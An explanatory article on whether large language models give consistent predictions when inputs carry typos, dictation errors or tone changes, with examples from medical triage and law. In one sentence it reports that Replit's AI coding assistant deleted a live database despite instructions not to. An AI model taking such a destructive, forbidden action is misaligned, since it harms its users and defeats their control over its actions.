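# Consistent predictions under noisy inputs in high-stakes uses of large language models

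## What a consistent prediction is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text. It takes text as input and produces text or scores. Developers build LLMs into software that makes decisions, such as which patient to see first, whether a contract contains a termination clause, or which department should handle a message. People may type the input in a hurry, dictate it, scan it, or include details irrelevant to the decision. A prediction is consistent if such differences in the input don't change it.

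In an invented example, a patient writes to a clinic: "My chest has felt tight since this morning and my left arm is heavy. I am 58." The clinic's software, which triages messages as emergency, same-day or routine, returns "emergency". The patient could instead have typed the message on a phone while walking: "my chset has felt tihgt since this mornign and my left arm is heavy. im 58". For this version, the software returns "same-day". Both messages describe the same symptoms, and a nurse would read them the same way.

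### How a decision comes out of a model

The prediction is the decision that a program reads from a model's output, "emergency" or "same-day" in the example. An ordinary LLM writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and other software then looks for the decision in that text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues gave models 800 clinical texts and asked three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test, referral or similar resource. They asked each question three times and used a small LLM to extract the yes or no from each answer, a step that could introduce its own mistakes. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes reading a decision from generated text as indirect, and notes that the model's probability for its answer is usually unavailable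 or unreliable.

A typed decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing an answer. The name is recent. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), the company TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial model of this type, in September 2026, though researchers had read label probabilities out of language models for years. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) defines the type as a function from a text s, a question q and options o₁ … o_k to probabilities p₁ … p_k that add up to one. The model gives each option a score z, and the probability of option j is exp(z_j/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_i/T) over all options i, where T is a constant that flattens or sharpens the distribution. The scores can come from a purpose-built output layer or from the scores an LLM already assigns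 to possible next tokens (*SO-Arena*, 2026). The prediction is normally the option with the highest probability.

A model's first-token probabilities can favor one option even when the model would give another in its written answer. Tang and Zheng cite earlier work that found this disagreement. Anyone who claims that an LLM is consistent therefore has to specify how its decisions were read.

Probabilities also show that a small change can cause a flip, which is a change of prediction between two versions of a case. Suppose the clean message gets 0.52 for emergency, 0.40 for same-day and 0.08 for routine, and the mistyped one gets 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. No probability has moved by more than 0.11, but the prediction has dropped from emergency to same-day. A larger fall in the probability of emergency, from 0.97 to 0.60, would have left the prediction at emergency.

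### Where the noise comes from

Typing is the most familiar source of noise. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitate typing errors by replacing a letter with one from a neighboring key ("expkains" for "explains") or by swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde" for "melted"). They also imitate dictation by adding "um" or "you know" where a speaker would pause.

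Speech recognition errors are harder to spot because they are often real words. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* covered 217 clinical notes and found an error rate of 7.4% in the raw output and 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist reviewed it. Only 5.7% of the raw errors were clinically significant. A later review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, finds that clinically significant errors persist, particularly in drug names, measurements, negation, and left versus right. Software that listens to a whole consultation and drafts the note can also attach a statement to the wrong person. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's.

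Text extracted from scans and photographs can contain misread characters. In *Automated image transcription for perinatal blood pressure monitoring using mobile health technology*, software read blood pressure from photographs of the monitor. It was generally right more than 90% of the time, and its mistakes were often in the last digit, where they did little harm. Lighting and the make of the device affected its accuracy.

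The way people write also adds noise. Patients use dialect, everyday words in place of medical terms, and sometimes two languages in one sentence. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical test questions in 15 languages, includes language mixing, misspelled medical terms, confusing abbreviations, and passages that are medically plausible but irrelevant. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) warns that irrelevant detail can mislead a model even when every word is spelled correctly. Tone is another source of noise. Gourabathina and colleagues had an LLM rewrite patients' messages to sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of") or expressive ("wow", "really"), and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tests the same two tones in triage.

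Format and order vary most in notes that staff write for each other. One nurse records "BP 120/70 mmHg", another writes "BP 120/70", and a third puts the pulse first and separates the values with semicolons. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) collected such variations from patient notes and found that order and punctuation had a negligible effect on the models it tested. Larger changes of format are more likely to alter the content. Gourabathina and colleagues turned case descriptions into simulated conversations and then into summaries, and acknowledged that the new forms might obscure clinical information or make it less prominent.

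### The definition

Let x be an input and f(x) the prediction that a system makes from it. Let N(x) be a stated set of meaning-preserving changes to x, that is, altered versions that should leave the right answer as it was. The system is consistent on x if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in N(x).

Here f is the whole system, including the prompt and the software that reads the decision, so changing the prompt changes f. The equation compares two outputs and does not use the correct answer, so a clinic could test for consistency on thousands of old messages that no doctor has labeled, as long as someone confirms that the altered versions mean the same as the originals.

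Consistency requires the same prediction for every altered version in the set, so one different prediction breaks it. Checking ten versions that agree still leaves most of a large set untested. The invented patient's message has fifteen words with at least two letters, which gives 455 ways to pick three to misspell, not counting the different ways to misspell each word. The set also has to be specified, because "consistent under typing errors" could refer to one wrong letter in a message or to one in every third word. Zhu and colleagues alone used four error rates, from 5% to 30% of words.

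### Accuracy and robustness

A system is accurate on x when its prediction f(x) equals the right answer y. It is robust on x when f(x') = y for every x' in N(x), a set that includes x itself. A system is therefore robust on x exactly when it is both consistent and accurate on x. Consistency without accuracy is easy to achieve. For example, software that answers "routine" to every message is perfectly consistent, but it is dangerous because it mislabels every urgent message.

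For the invented patient the right answer is "emergency", and two versions of the message can come out as follows.

| Clean version | Version with typing errors | Which is right | Consistent | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | emergency | both | yes | yes |
| emergency | same-day | clean only | no | no |
| same-day | emergency | noisy only | no | no |
| routine | routine | neither | yes | no |
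| routine | same-day | neither | no | no |

The last row needs at least three options. With a plain yes or no, two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer.

Average accuracy can hide the second and third rows because their effects cancel out. If ten patients in a hundred fall in the second row and ten in the third, while the other eighty get the same level twice, accuracy is identical on clean and noisy text, but twenty patients' triage levels depend on how their messages are typed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they rephrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, yet up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse.

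The fourth row is also common, at least among weak models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated among smaller models, at −0.51. The less capable ones tended to repeat the same answer, often a wrong one. Among the more advanced models, high consistency tended to go with correct answers, but part of that link is automatic, since a model that is always right always gives answers that agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) accounts for this overlap by sorting pairs of answers into both correct, one correct and both incorrect, then testing whether a method makes answers agree more often once these groups are taken into account.

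Published work uses "consistency" and "robustness" with overlapping meanings. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean strict agreement between outputs, which is consistency, and counts a change in the model's randomness setting as one of the variations. Ghosh and colleagues treat consistency as one specific test of robustness, in which they add a risk factor to a case, cancel it in the question, and check whether the answer stays the same. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses "answer consistency" to mean agreement between answers when exactly the same question is repeated.

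### The same input twice

Repeat-run variation is the difference between the answers a model gives to the same input on separate runs. It complicates the definition, in which f(x) is a single fixed answer.

LLMs usually choose each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score, but repeating the same request often still produces different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the company Thinking Machines, reports that one request sent a thousand times to a large open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

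The cause is other people's traffic, which changes how many requests a server handles in each batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to swap two tokens with almost equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model over 32,640 steps, alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, all among the 4.3% where the two leading scores were closest. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all thousand texts came out identical.

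Typed decision models also show some variation. Tang and Zheng report that 4 of 510 Jev labels changed when they repeated a test identically.

A test that runs the clean and the noisy version once each will therefore count some of this as an effect of the wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the two effects separately. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 when the input stayed the same and 0.57 when it changed. Differently worded outputs can carry the same decision, so flips would be rarer. The remedy is to repeat the unchanged input too, and to attribute to the wording only the disagreement beyond that found between repeats. Where repeats disagree, f(x) can stand for the most common answer over many runs.

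### Small edits and full rewrites

Counting changed letters or words is not a safe way to define N(x), because a small change in spelling can reverse the meaning. Hypertension is high blood pressure and hypotension is low blood pressure. The words differ by two letters, but the conditions call for opposite treatment. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, describes a similar mix-up between two drugs. A medical team ordered minoxidil for a patient with severe hypertension and chest pain, but the pharmacy sent midodrine, which treats low blood pressure, and a nurse caught the error.

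A one-character error can change the meaning of an input. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a patient whose speech-recognized note gave an insulin dose of 80 units instead of 8. The patient died. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* found "upper right canine" transcribed as "upper left canine", which is a different tooth but still reads correctly. A model that gave the same answer to both the intended and the transcribed version would usually be making a mistake. Consistency also cannot correct an input whose meaning has already changed. "80 units" is clear and correctly spelled, so someone who knows what the doctor dictated has to check the note before the model receives it.

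Automatic measures of similarity have the same problem. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. They use an entailment model, a program that tests whether one sentence follows from another, and accept a rewording only if it passes in both directions. An LLM then reviews the result, and a clinical expert audits it.

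At the other extreme, a rewrite can replace much of a question's wording without changing its answer. Faghih and colleagues kept only rewordings whose word overlap with the original was below 80%, then applied an LLM judge and a two-way entailment check. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that both questions asked for exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. That rate is high, but a few flips may still have been correct responses to a changed question.

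Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the decision being made. Before swapping patients' genders, Gourabathina and colleagues removed every case involving conditions such as pregnancy or ovarian cancer, because the swap would change the right answer in those cases. Whether their change to an uncertain tone preserves meaning is more debatable. "I think I possibly have chest pain" gives a doctor slightly different information from "I have chest pain", so some change of prediction might be defensible.

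This demand for consistency under noisy inputs comes from *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). They named noisy inputs as a barrier to using LLMs in high-stakes fields such as finance and medicine, and asked that predictions stay the same when the input changes slightly. In their example, ChatGPT reversed its judgment of a tweet's sentiment after a small edit. The underlying principle is older, and Faghih and colleagues credit its formal statement to the invariance tests of Ribeiro and colleagues. Researchers could also already prove, for a given input, that no change to a certain share of its words would alter the prediction. The proof relies on copies of the input with words randomly blanked out. Zhang and colleagues had the LLM itself repair these copies, which allowed the proof to cover a larger share of the words.

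Their formal condition differs from their opening demand in two ways. It requires f(x') = y, which is robustness, and it defines the set of allowed inputs by counting changed words. Up to a share d of the words may change, and any word may replace any other, since nobody knows in advance what noise will occur. In a message of twenty words with d at 10%, two words may change, and one of them may be "hypertension" becoming "hypotension". A system that met the condition would keep its old answer for a patient who now needs the opposite treatment. No useful system could meet the condition on all texts, because changing one word at a time can turn any text into any other of the same length, and the system would have to give them all the same answer. Allowing only changes that preserve meaning avoids this problem, because each change keeps the right answer and no series of them can turn an emergency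 into a routine case. But someone then has to judge meaning, which is much harder than counting words.

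## Why inconsistent predictions do harm when stakes are high

A clinic or a court has four main reasons to pay experts to check that an altered message still means the same. When predictions are inconsistent, they contain errors that nobody notices, similar cases get different predictions, people who write with difficulty tend to be harmed, and published accuracy figures are a poor guide to the system in use. Each argument has limits, and critics object to the whole idea that consistency matters.

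### Errors that nobody notices

If two versions of a case need the same answer and get different ones, at least one answer is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a testing method on this point. Each of their rules has the form "if the inputs stand in relation P, the right answers must stand in relation Q". For meaning-preserving changes, P is "these texts describe the same case" and Q is "the answers are equal". A model that breaks a rule is wrong on at least one input, though the test doesn't show which. Other rules compare different cases. For example, adding a crime to a suspect's record should never make bail more likely, but with GPT-3.5-turbo it sometimes did.

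A consistency test works even when nobody can know the right answer. If a court jails a suspect because software predicts another crime, nobody ever learns whether the prediction was right. Even very skilled programs can be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human, scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 boards in ways that cannot affect who wins. The score changed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of them, and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%.

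A nonzero flip rate also gives a lower bound on the error rate. If the clean and noisy versions get different predictions in a share r of cases, at least one prediction is wrong in each of those cases. The error rates on the two versions therefore add up to at least r, and their average is at least r/2. For example, if a clinic finds flips in 8% of its old messages, its software's average error rate across the two versions is at least 4%.

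All this assumes that each case has one right answer. Two good nurses might disagree about whether a rash needs a same-day appointment, and a model that switches between two defensible answers may harm nobody. It is still hard to explain to the patient why the decision depended on spelling.

In daily use, the patient sends one message and the software returns one level, so there is no second result to compare it with, and a wrong "same-day" looks the same as a correct one. The Harvard Business Review article *Noise* describes a financial firm that discovered a similar problem when a longtime customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

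### Like cases, different treatment

A second argument is about fairness, and it applies even when nobody knows which answer was right. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the old principle of treating like cases alike into a mathematical condition. A system M assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. For every two people x and y, the condition is

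D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how much the people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and D measures the distance between their distributions. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If two patients have the same symptoms, d is zero, so the condition requires that both have the same chance of each triage level, however they write.

Software that turns probabilities into decisions can turn a small difference into a large one, as it does for the invented patient with chest pain. The typing errors moved the probabilities of the three levels by 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04, so the distance D between the two versions is half the sum, or 0.11, which a regulator might tolerate. But the software always picks the level with the highest probability, so one version gets "emergency" and the other gets "same-day". The distance between those outcomes is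 1, the largest possible.

The software could avoid this jump by drawing the triage level at random, using the model's probabilities. The two versions would then have similar chances of getting each level, but even the correctly spelled message would get same-day with probability 0.40. The condition of Dwork and colleagues permits such random draws, while consistency as defined here requires the same answer. Giving every person the same distribution also satisfies their condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it.

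The condition applies to real individuals, not to every possible description of them. Strictly, it therefore compares two patients who have the same symptoms but write differently, rather than two wordings of one patient's message. Both comparisons lead to the same demand.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that choosing d is the hard part. They expect it to be society's best current approximation, open to public debate and perhaps set by a regulator. The choice is easy for typing errors, since a swapped letter that leaves the meaning clear adds no distance. It is harder for a hesitant tone, because doctors may disagree about how informative it is.

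### Who bears the errors

People who write in a second language, in pain or in a panic send noisier text than others. If noise causes wrong predictions, these people will get wrong predictions more often.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) adds typing errors and extra spaces to patients' messages to represent people with limited English or little experience with technology, and uncertain language to represent people with health anxiety. According to the MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine types of change in the study made the four models 7 to 9 percent more likely to suggest that patients manage at home. A patient who wrongly stays at home may die, which is worse than making a needless visit. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for women, and they more often told women to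 stay at home even after the researchers had removed all signs of gender.

More recent work suggests that spelling is only part of the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had an LLM translate real Chinese users' requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but weak organization and a narrow vocabulary in the prompt carried over. A one-point increase in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

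Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and coherence. Their quality scores support this less clearly, since spelling and punctuation had one of the larger effects. An LLM gave those scores, which agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation of 0.55). The tasks were all writing tasks, so the results show worse service but not how often a decision would change.

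Researchers call this kind of disparity a quality-of-service harm. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models did worse for speakers of non-standard dialects on tasks from text classification to question answering. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that models gave worse answers to users who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. Not every test finds an effect of dialect itself. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tested models as judges of noisy texts, particles from several varieties of English caused almost the same flip rates as ordinary social-media fillers.

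The people who send noisy text may also be the least able to spot a bad answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) makes this argument about people who go to court without a lawyer. A lawyer can check a doubtful answer, but someone who has never read a statute may trust it, especially if it fits what they already believed. About three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer, and in New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had none.

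Consistency would solve only part of the problem for people without lawyers, who also leave out important facts. A message without the decisive fact describes a different case, so a different answer may be correct.

### Accuracy on text that nobody sends

Suppose a hospital buys software that was 95% accurate in tests. If the test messages were clean and the patients' messages are not, that figure describes conditions the hospital will rarely see. Lou and Shin say that legal benchmarks have this flaw because experts have already put the facts in order and removed the irrelevant ones. They call the resulting score an upper bound, and argue that published scores could rise while the lower bound, which is the score on text from ordinary people, does not improve.

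One paper tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice law questions, adding typing errors to between a quarter and half of the words or surrounding the questions with descriptions of scenery. Accuracy generally fell and the models' ranking changed, so a buyer who chose the most accurate model on clean text might not get the best one for real messages. The paper presents this only as a demonstration. Misspelling every second word is extreme, and 100 questions are too few to rank similar models with confidence.

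How far clean accuracy can mislead depends on the flip rate. Let a be the share of cases that go from right to wrong when the text becomes noisy, and b the share that go from wrong to right. Then

accuracy on noisy text = accuracy on clean text − a + b.

The flip rate is at least a + b, so the two accuracies can't differ by more than the flip rate. If a model flips on 2% of cases, its clean accuracy is within two percentage points of its accuracy on that kind of noisy text. Some recent models are about that steady. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, the GPT model's flip rate was near 2% for each single type of noise at a realistic intensity, while a Llama model's reached 12% on one type. Every model flipped more often when several types of noise were combined. This argument is therefore weaker than it used to be for the best models under mild noise.

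High average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. If one patient in ten writes in a second language, and the software is right on 80% of their messages and about 97% of everyone else's, its overall accuracy is about 95%.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily behave more consistently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, that carry out tasks by using other software. Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, a score that combines repeatability, resistance to perturbations, and how well a model's confidence matches its results. They compare this with aviation, where US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and don't accept good average performance as a substitute.

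### People are inconsistent too

Supporters of automation can answer that human experts also disagree, often badly. *Noise*, a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about this disagreement. It uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments, not errors in a text. The book summarizes a study in which the average criminal sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges for the same case differed by 3.5 years. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' prices for the same case to vary by about 10%. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* puts the actual figure at about 55%.

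Judgments vary because some judges are harsher than others, because they disagree about which kinds of case deserve severity, and because the same person can decide differently on another day. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

These findings are a good reason not to demand perfection from software that replaces such people. If a model's predictions vary less than the nurses' decisions did and are no less accurate, patients benefit even though some predictions still flip. But Kahneman and his co-authors regard human variation as a source of error and injustice, so their work gives no reason to be complacent about the same fault in a machine.

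Sibony and Sunstein recommend algorithms partly because they return the same output for the same input. A checklist or a formula with fixed fields does this, and differences in patients' spelling don't affect it. But two patients with the same illness almost never send an LLM identical text, and it may give different answers even when the text is identical.

Whether models are more consistent than people depends on the task. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared code that human experts and a leading model wrote for a data analysis, and the experts did better on average and varied less. In the MedPerturb study, clinicians changed their treatment advice less than the models did when only a patient's gender or style of writing changed. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), a study of disability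 assessments, neither experts' nor models' decisions to grant benefits were significantly related to their own ratings of how well the person functioned.

*What 12,000 Tests Reveal About AI and Legal Consistency* (National Law Review, 2025) argues that a model's inconsistency is harder to anticipate than a person's. Human inconsistency tends to follow recognizable causes, such as fatigue or a judge's politics, while a model's answers to a repeated legal question vary at random. This is a fair description of how answers vary when the same question is run repeatedly. Changes caused by wording may be worse, because they can depend on how a person writes. Someone who always writes in halting English may get the same error every time, not just once by bad luck.

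### Consistent and wrong

Another objection is that a model can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a table of genes with statistics on how strongly each gene's activity differed between two conditions. The models selected genes by a stated statistical rule, ten times for each task. A standard statistical program produced the reference answer from the same data.

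Riasat compared lists of genes with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common. On a task that asked for the top 20 genes among borderline cases, each model listed the same genes every time, for an index of 1.00. Agreement with the reference was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.14 for GPT-5.2, which means about five genes in common if both lists have 20.

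Riasat also tried two prompts that differed slightly in wording. Claude's lists were the same for both (1.00), GPT's overlapped substantially (0.74), and Gemini's had little in common (0.08). Gemini was the most sensitive to wording, although it had matched the reference perfectly on the borderline task. Claude was the most consistent but had matched none of the reference genes, so anyone who ran it ten times and trusted the unanimous answer would have been misled. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. The study used one dataset, and its two prompts were not quite equivalent, since one emphasized statistical significance and the other the size of the effect.

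Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and a hospital that tests for consistency still has to test for accuracy.

Making a model more consistent can make it less accurate. For numerical judgments, Kahneman notes that the average squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the scatter of the errors), so reducing noise always helps if the bias stays the same. This doesn't hold for a choice between options. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 70% of the ways to word it. If developers make it always return its most common answer, it will be right every time, but if it had started at 30%, the same change would make it wrong every time. Jason Collins makes a similar point about human decisions, that a biased decision-maker with little noise is always wrong, while one with a lot of noise is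 occasionally right by luck.

### When scattered errors do less harm

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman go further, arguing that an arbitrary decision, taken alone, need not wrong anyone. Their main examples are hiring and lending. If a bank's software turns down a good borrower because of a meaningless pattern in the data, the bank has served its own interests badly. But Creel and Hellman see no general duty to pursue one's own interests efficiently, so they think the borrower has no complaint on that ground. In their view, racial discrimination does wrong people, but not because it is arbitrary.

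Creel and Hellman give a similar answer to the principle of treating like cases alike. People are alike or unalike only for some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but very unequal at basketball. If a hiring tool picks only one of two equally skilled widget makers, it works less well than it could. Creel and Hellman think the employer loses out, but they see no moral wrong to the rejected applicant.

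Creel and Hellman worry about the same arbitrary rule being applied everywhere. Imagine that ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same software and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten. She gets one wrongful rejection on average in either case, but the shared system is far more likely to reject her everywhere. Separate systems trained on the same data may share their mistakes too. They therefore suggest that employers choose at random, for each decision, among several models that perform about equally well.

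That advice conflicts less with a demand for consistency than it appears to. Scattered errors help a good applicant who can try many employers, but a patient with chest pain may send only one message, so scattering the errors only changes which patients get the wrong answer. Creel and Hellman also limit their claim to fields without set criteria for decisions, and they accept that other rights can make arbitrary treatment wrong. Clinics and courts have set criteria and owe duties to the people before them.

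Creel and Hellman's concern about exclusion also strengthens the case against sensitivity to noisy text. If a widely used model marks down applications with unusual phrasing, an applicant who writes that way will be marked down by every employer that uses it. Employers could use different models, as they want, and still require each model to give the same answer whether or not an applicant misspells a word.

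### What raises the stakes

If a typing error changes a film recommendation, someone wastes an evening at most. Such a change does more harm when it affects a decision that is hard to undo or that nobody reviews, when the system handles many cases, or when the person affected cannot appeal.

A flip rate that sounds small can be unacceptable in a large system without review. A clinic can estimate how many harmful flips get through by multiplying the number of cases by the flip rate, the share of flips in the dangerous direction, and the share of those that nobody catches in time. If a group of clinics receives 500,000 messages a year, hasty typing flips 2% of the predictions, and half of those flips lower the urgency, then 5,000 messages are rated less urgent than they should be. If a nurse reads every message and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, 500 still get through.

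Errors do more harm when they can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. In medical triage, too, some errors can't be undone. A patient sent to the emergency department unnecessarily can go home again, but treatment may come too late for a patient who needed emergency care and waited until the afternoon.

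An appeal helps most when a human reads the case afresh or the person can add what the first message left out. Sending the same text back to the same software helps little. The person also has to suspect a mistake before appealing, and someone whose message got the wrong level because of its spelling cannot see that the same message, spelled correctly, would have got a different one.

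## How small changes in the input alter a model's answer

A misspelled word can change a triage level because an LLM processes text as tokens rather than letters. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The four open models (models that anyone can download) in the study by Zhu and colleagues have vocabularies of about 33,000 to 256,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, so "chest" is probably a single token. The tokenizer has to build the misspelling "chset" from smaller pieces, perhaps "ch" and "set", and the model receives those instead of the token for "chest".

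### From tokens to a decision

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most layers include a step called attention, which lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it. The model computes a weight for every earlier position, and the weights add up to one. When the model answers the triage question, "chest", "tight" and "arm" might get most of the weight. If the tokenizer has split "chest", the pieces take some of that weight but carry less of the word's meaning.

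After the last layer, the model computes a score for each option, or for each token it could write next, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program that reads the output then usually picks the option or token with the highest probability.

Zhu and colleagues followed one arithmetic problem through these steps. Keyboard errors lengthened it from 48 tokens to 63. In some of the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the fragments drew 67% of the attention. The model answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14. This was an extreme case. When keyboard errors affected 10% of words, damaged tokens drew on average about 8% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3.5-9B.

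### The margin

A shift in the scores changes the prediction only if it is larger than the lead of the top option. With two options, log-odds are a convenient way to measure that lead. If the model gives the leading option probability p, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

L is zero at 50%, where the options are tied. Suppose a misspelling lowers L by 0.5.

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Flip |
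|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.30 | 43% | yes |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.60 | 65% | no |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.44 | 92% | no |

A shift of this size flips every prediction that the model held at less than 62% and none that it held above that.

With three or more options, the top option's lead over the runner-up is ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. For the invented patient's clean message, the model gave emergency a probability of 0.52 and same-day 0.40, a lead of 0.26. The typing errors reduced this lead by 0.40, enough to put same-day ahead.

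A clinic still can't assume that every prediction made with 95% confidence is safe. Some input errors shift the log-odds by much more than 0.5, and models can also be wrong at very high confidence.

### What typing errors did in tests

Zhu and colleagues measured these effects on four sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence), and GSM8K (multi-step school arithmetic problems). They tested the four open models on 1,000 questions from each set, with three random draws of questions and errors. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on only 100 from each. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets when 10% of words each had one wrong or swapped letter.

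| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Filler words such as "um", which lengthen the text but leave the original words intact, did almost no harm. Even when the researchers added them at the 30% rate, no open model lost as much as five percentage points on any of the four sets.

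Having GPT-5.4 reason through intermediate steps before answering made no difference on clean text but increased its loss under keyboard errors from 9.3 points to 14.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps build on an early misreading. The comparison used 400 questions, and on PIQA the model lost less with reasoning on (8 points against 16). *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that extra reasoning recovers almost all of the loss from keyboard errors. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may not show the same losses.

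### How large the losses really are

Zhu and colleagues report three very different figures for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, all with errors in 10% of words.

| Experiment | Problems | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Control for length | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Token replacement | 100 | 80% | 42% | not tested |

Keyboard errors lowered scores by 18 points in the main test, 5 in the control and 38 in the smallest experiment. Swapped letters lowered them by 28 points in the main test and only 1 in the control. Chance can't plausibly explain such large differences between tests, so the study is better evidence that typing errors do harm than of how much harm they do.

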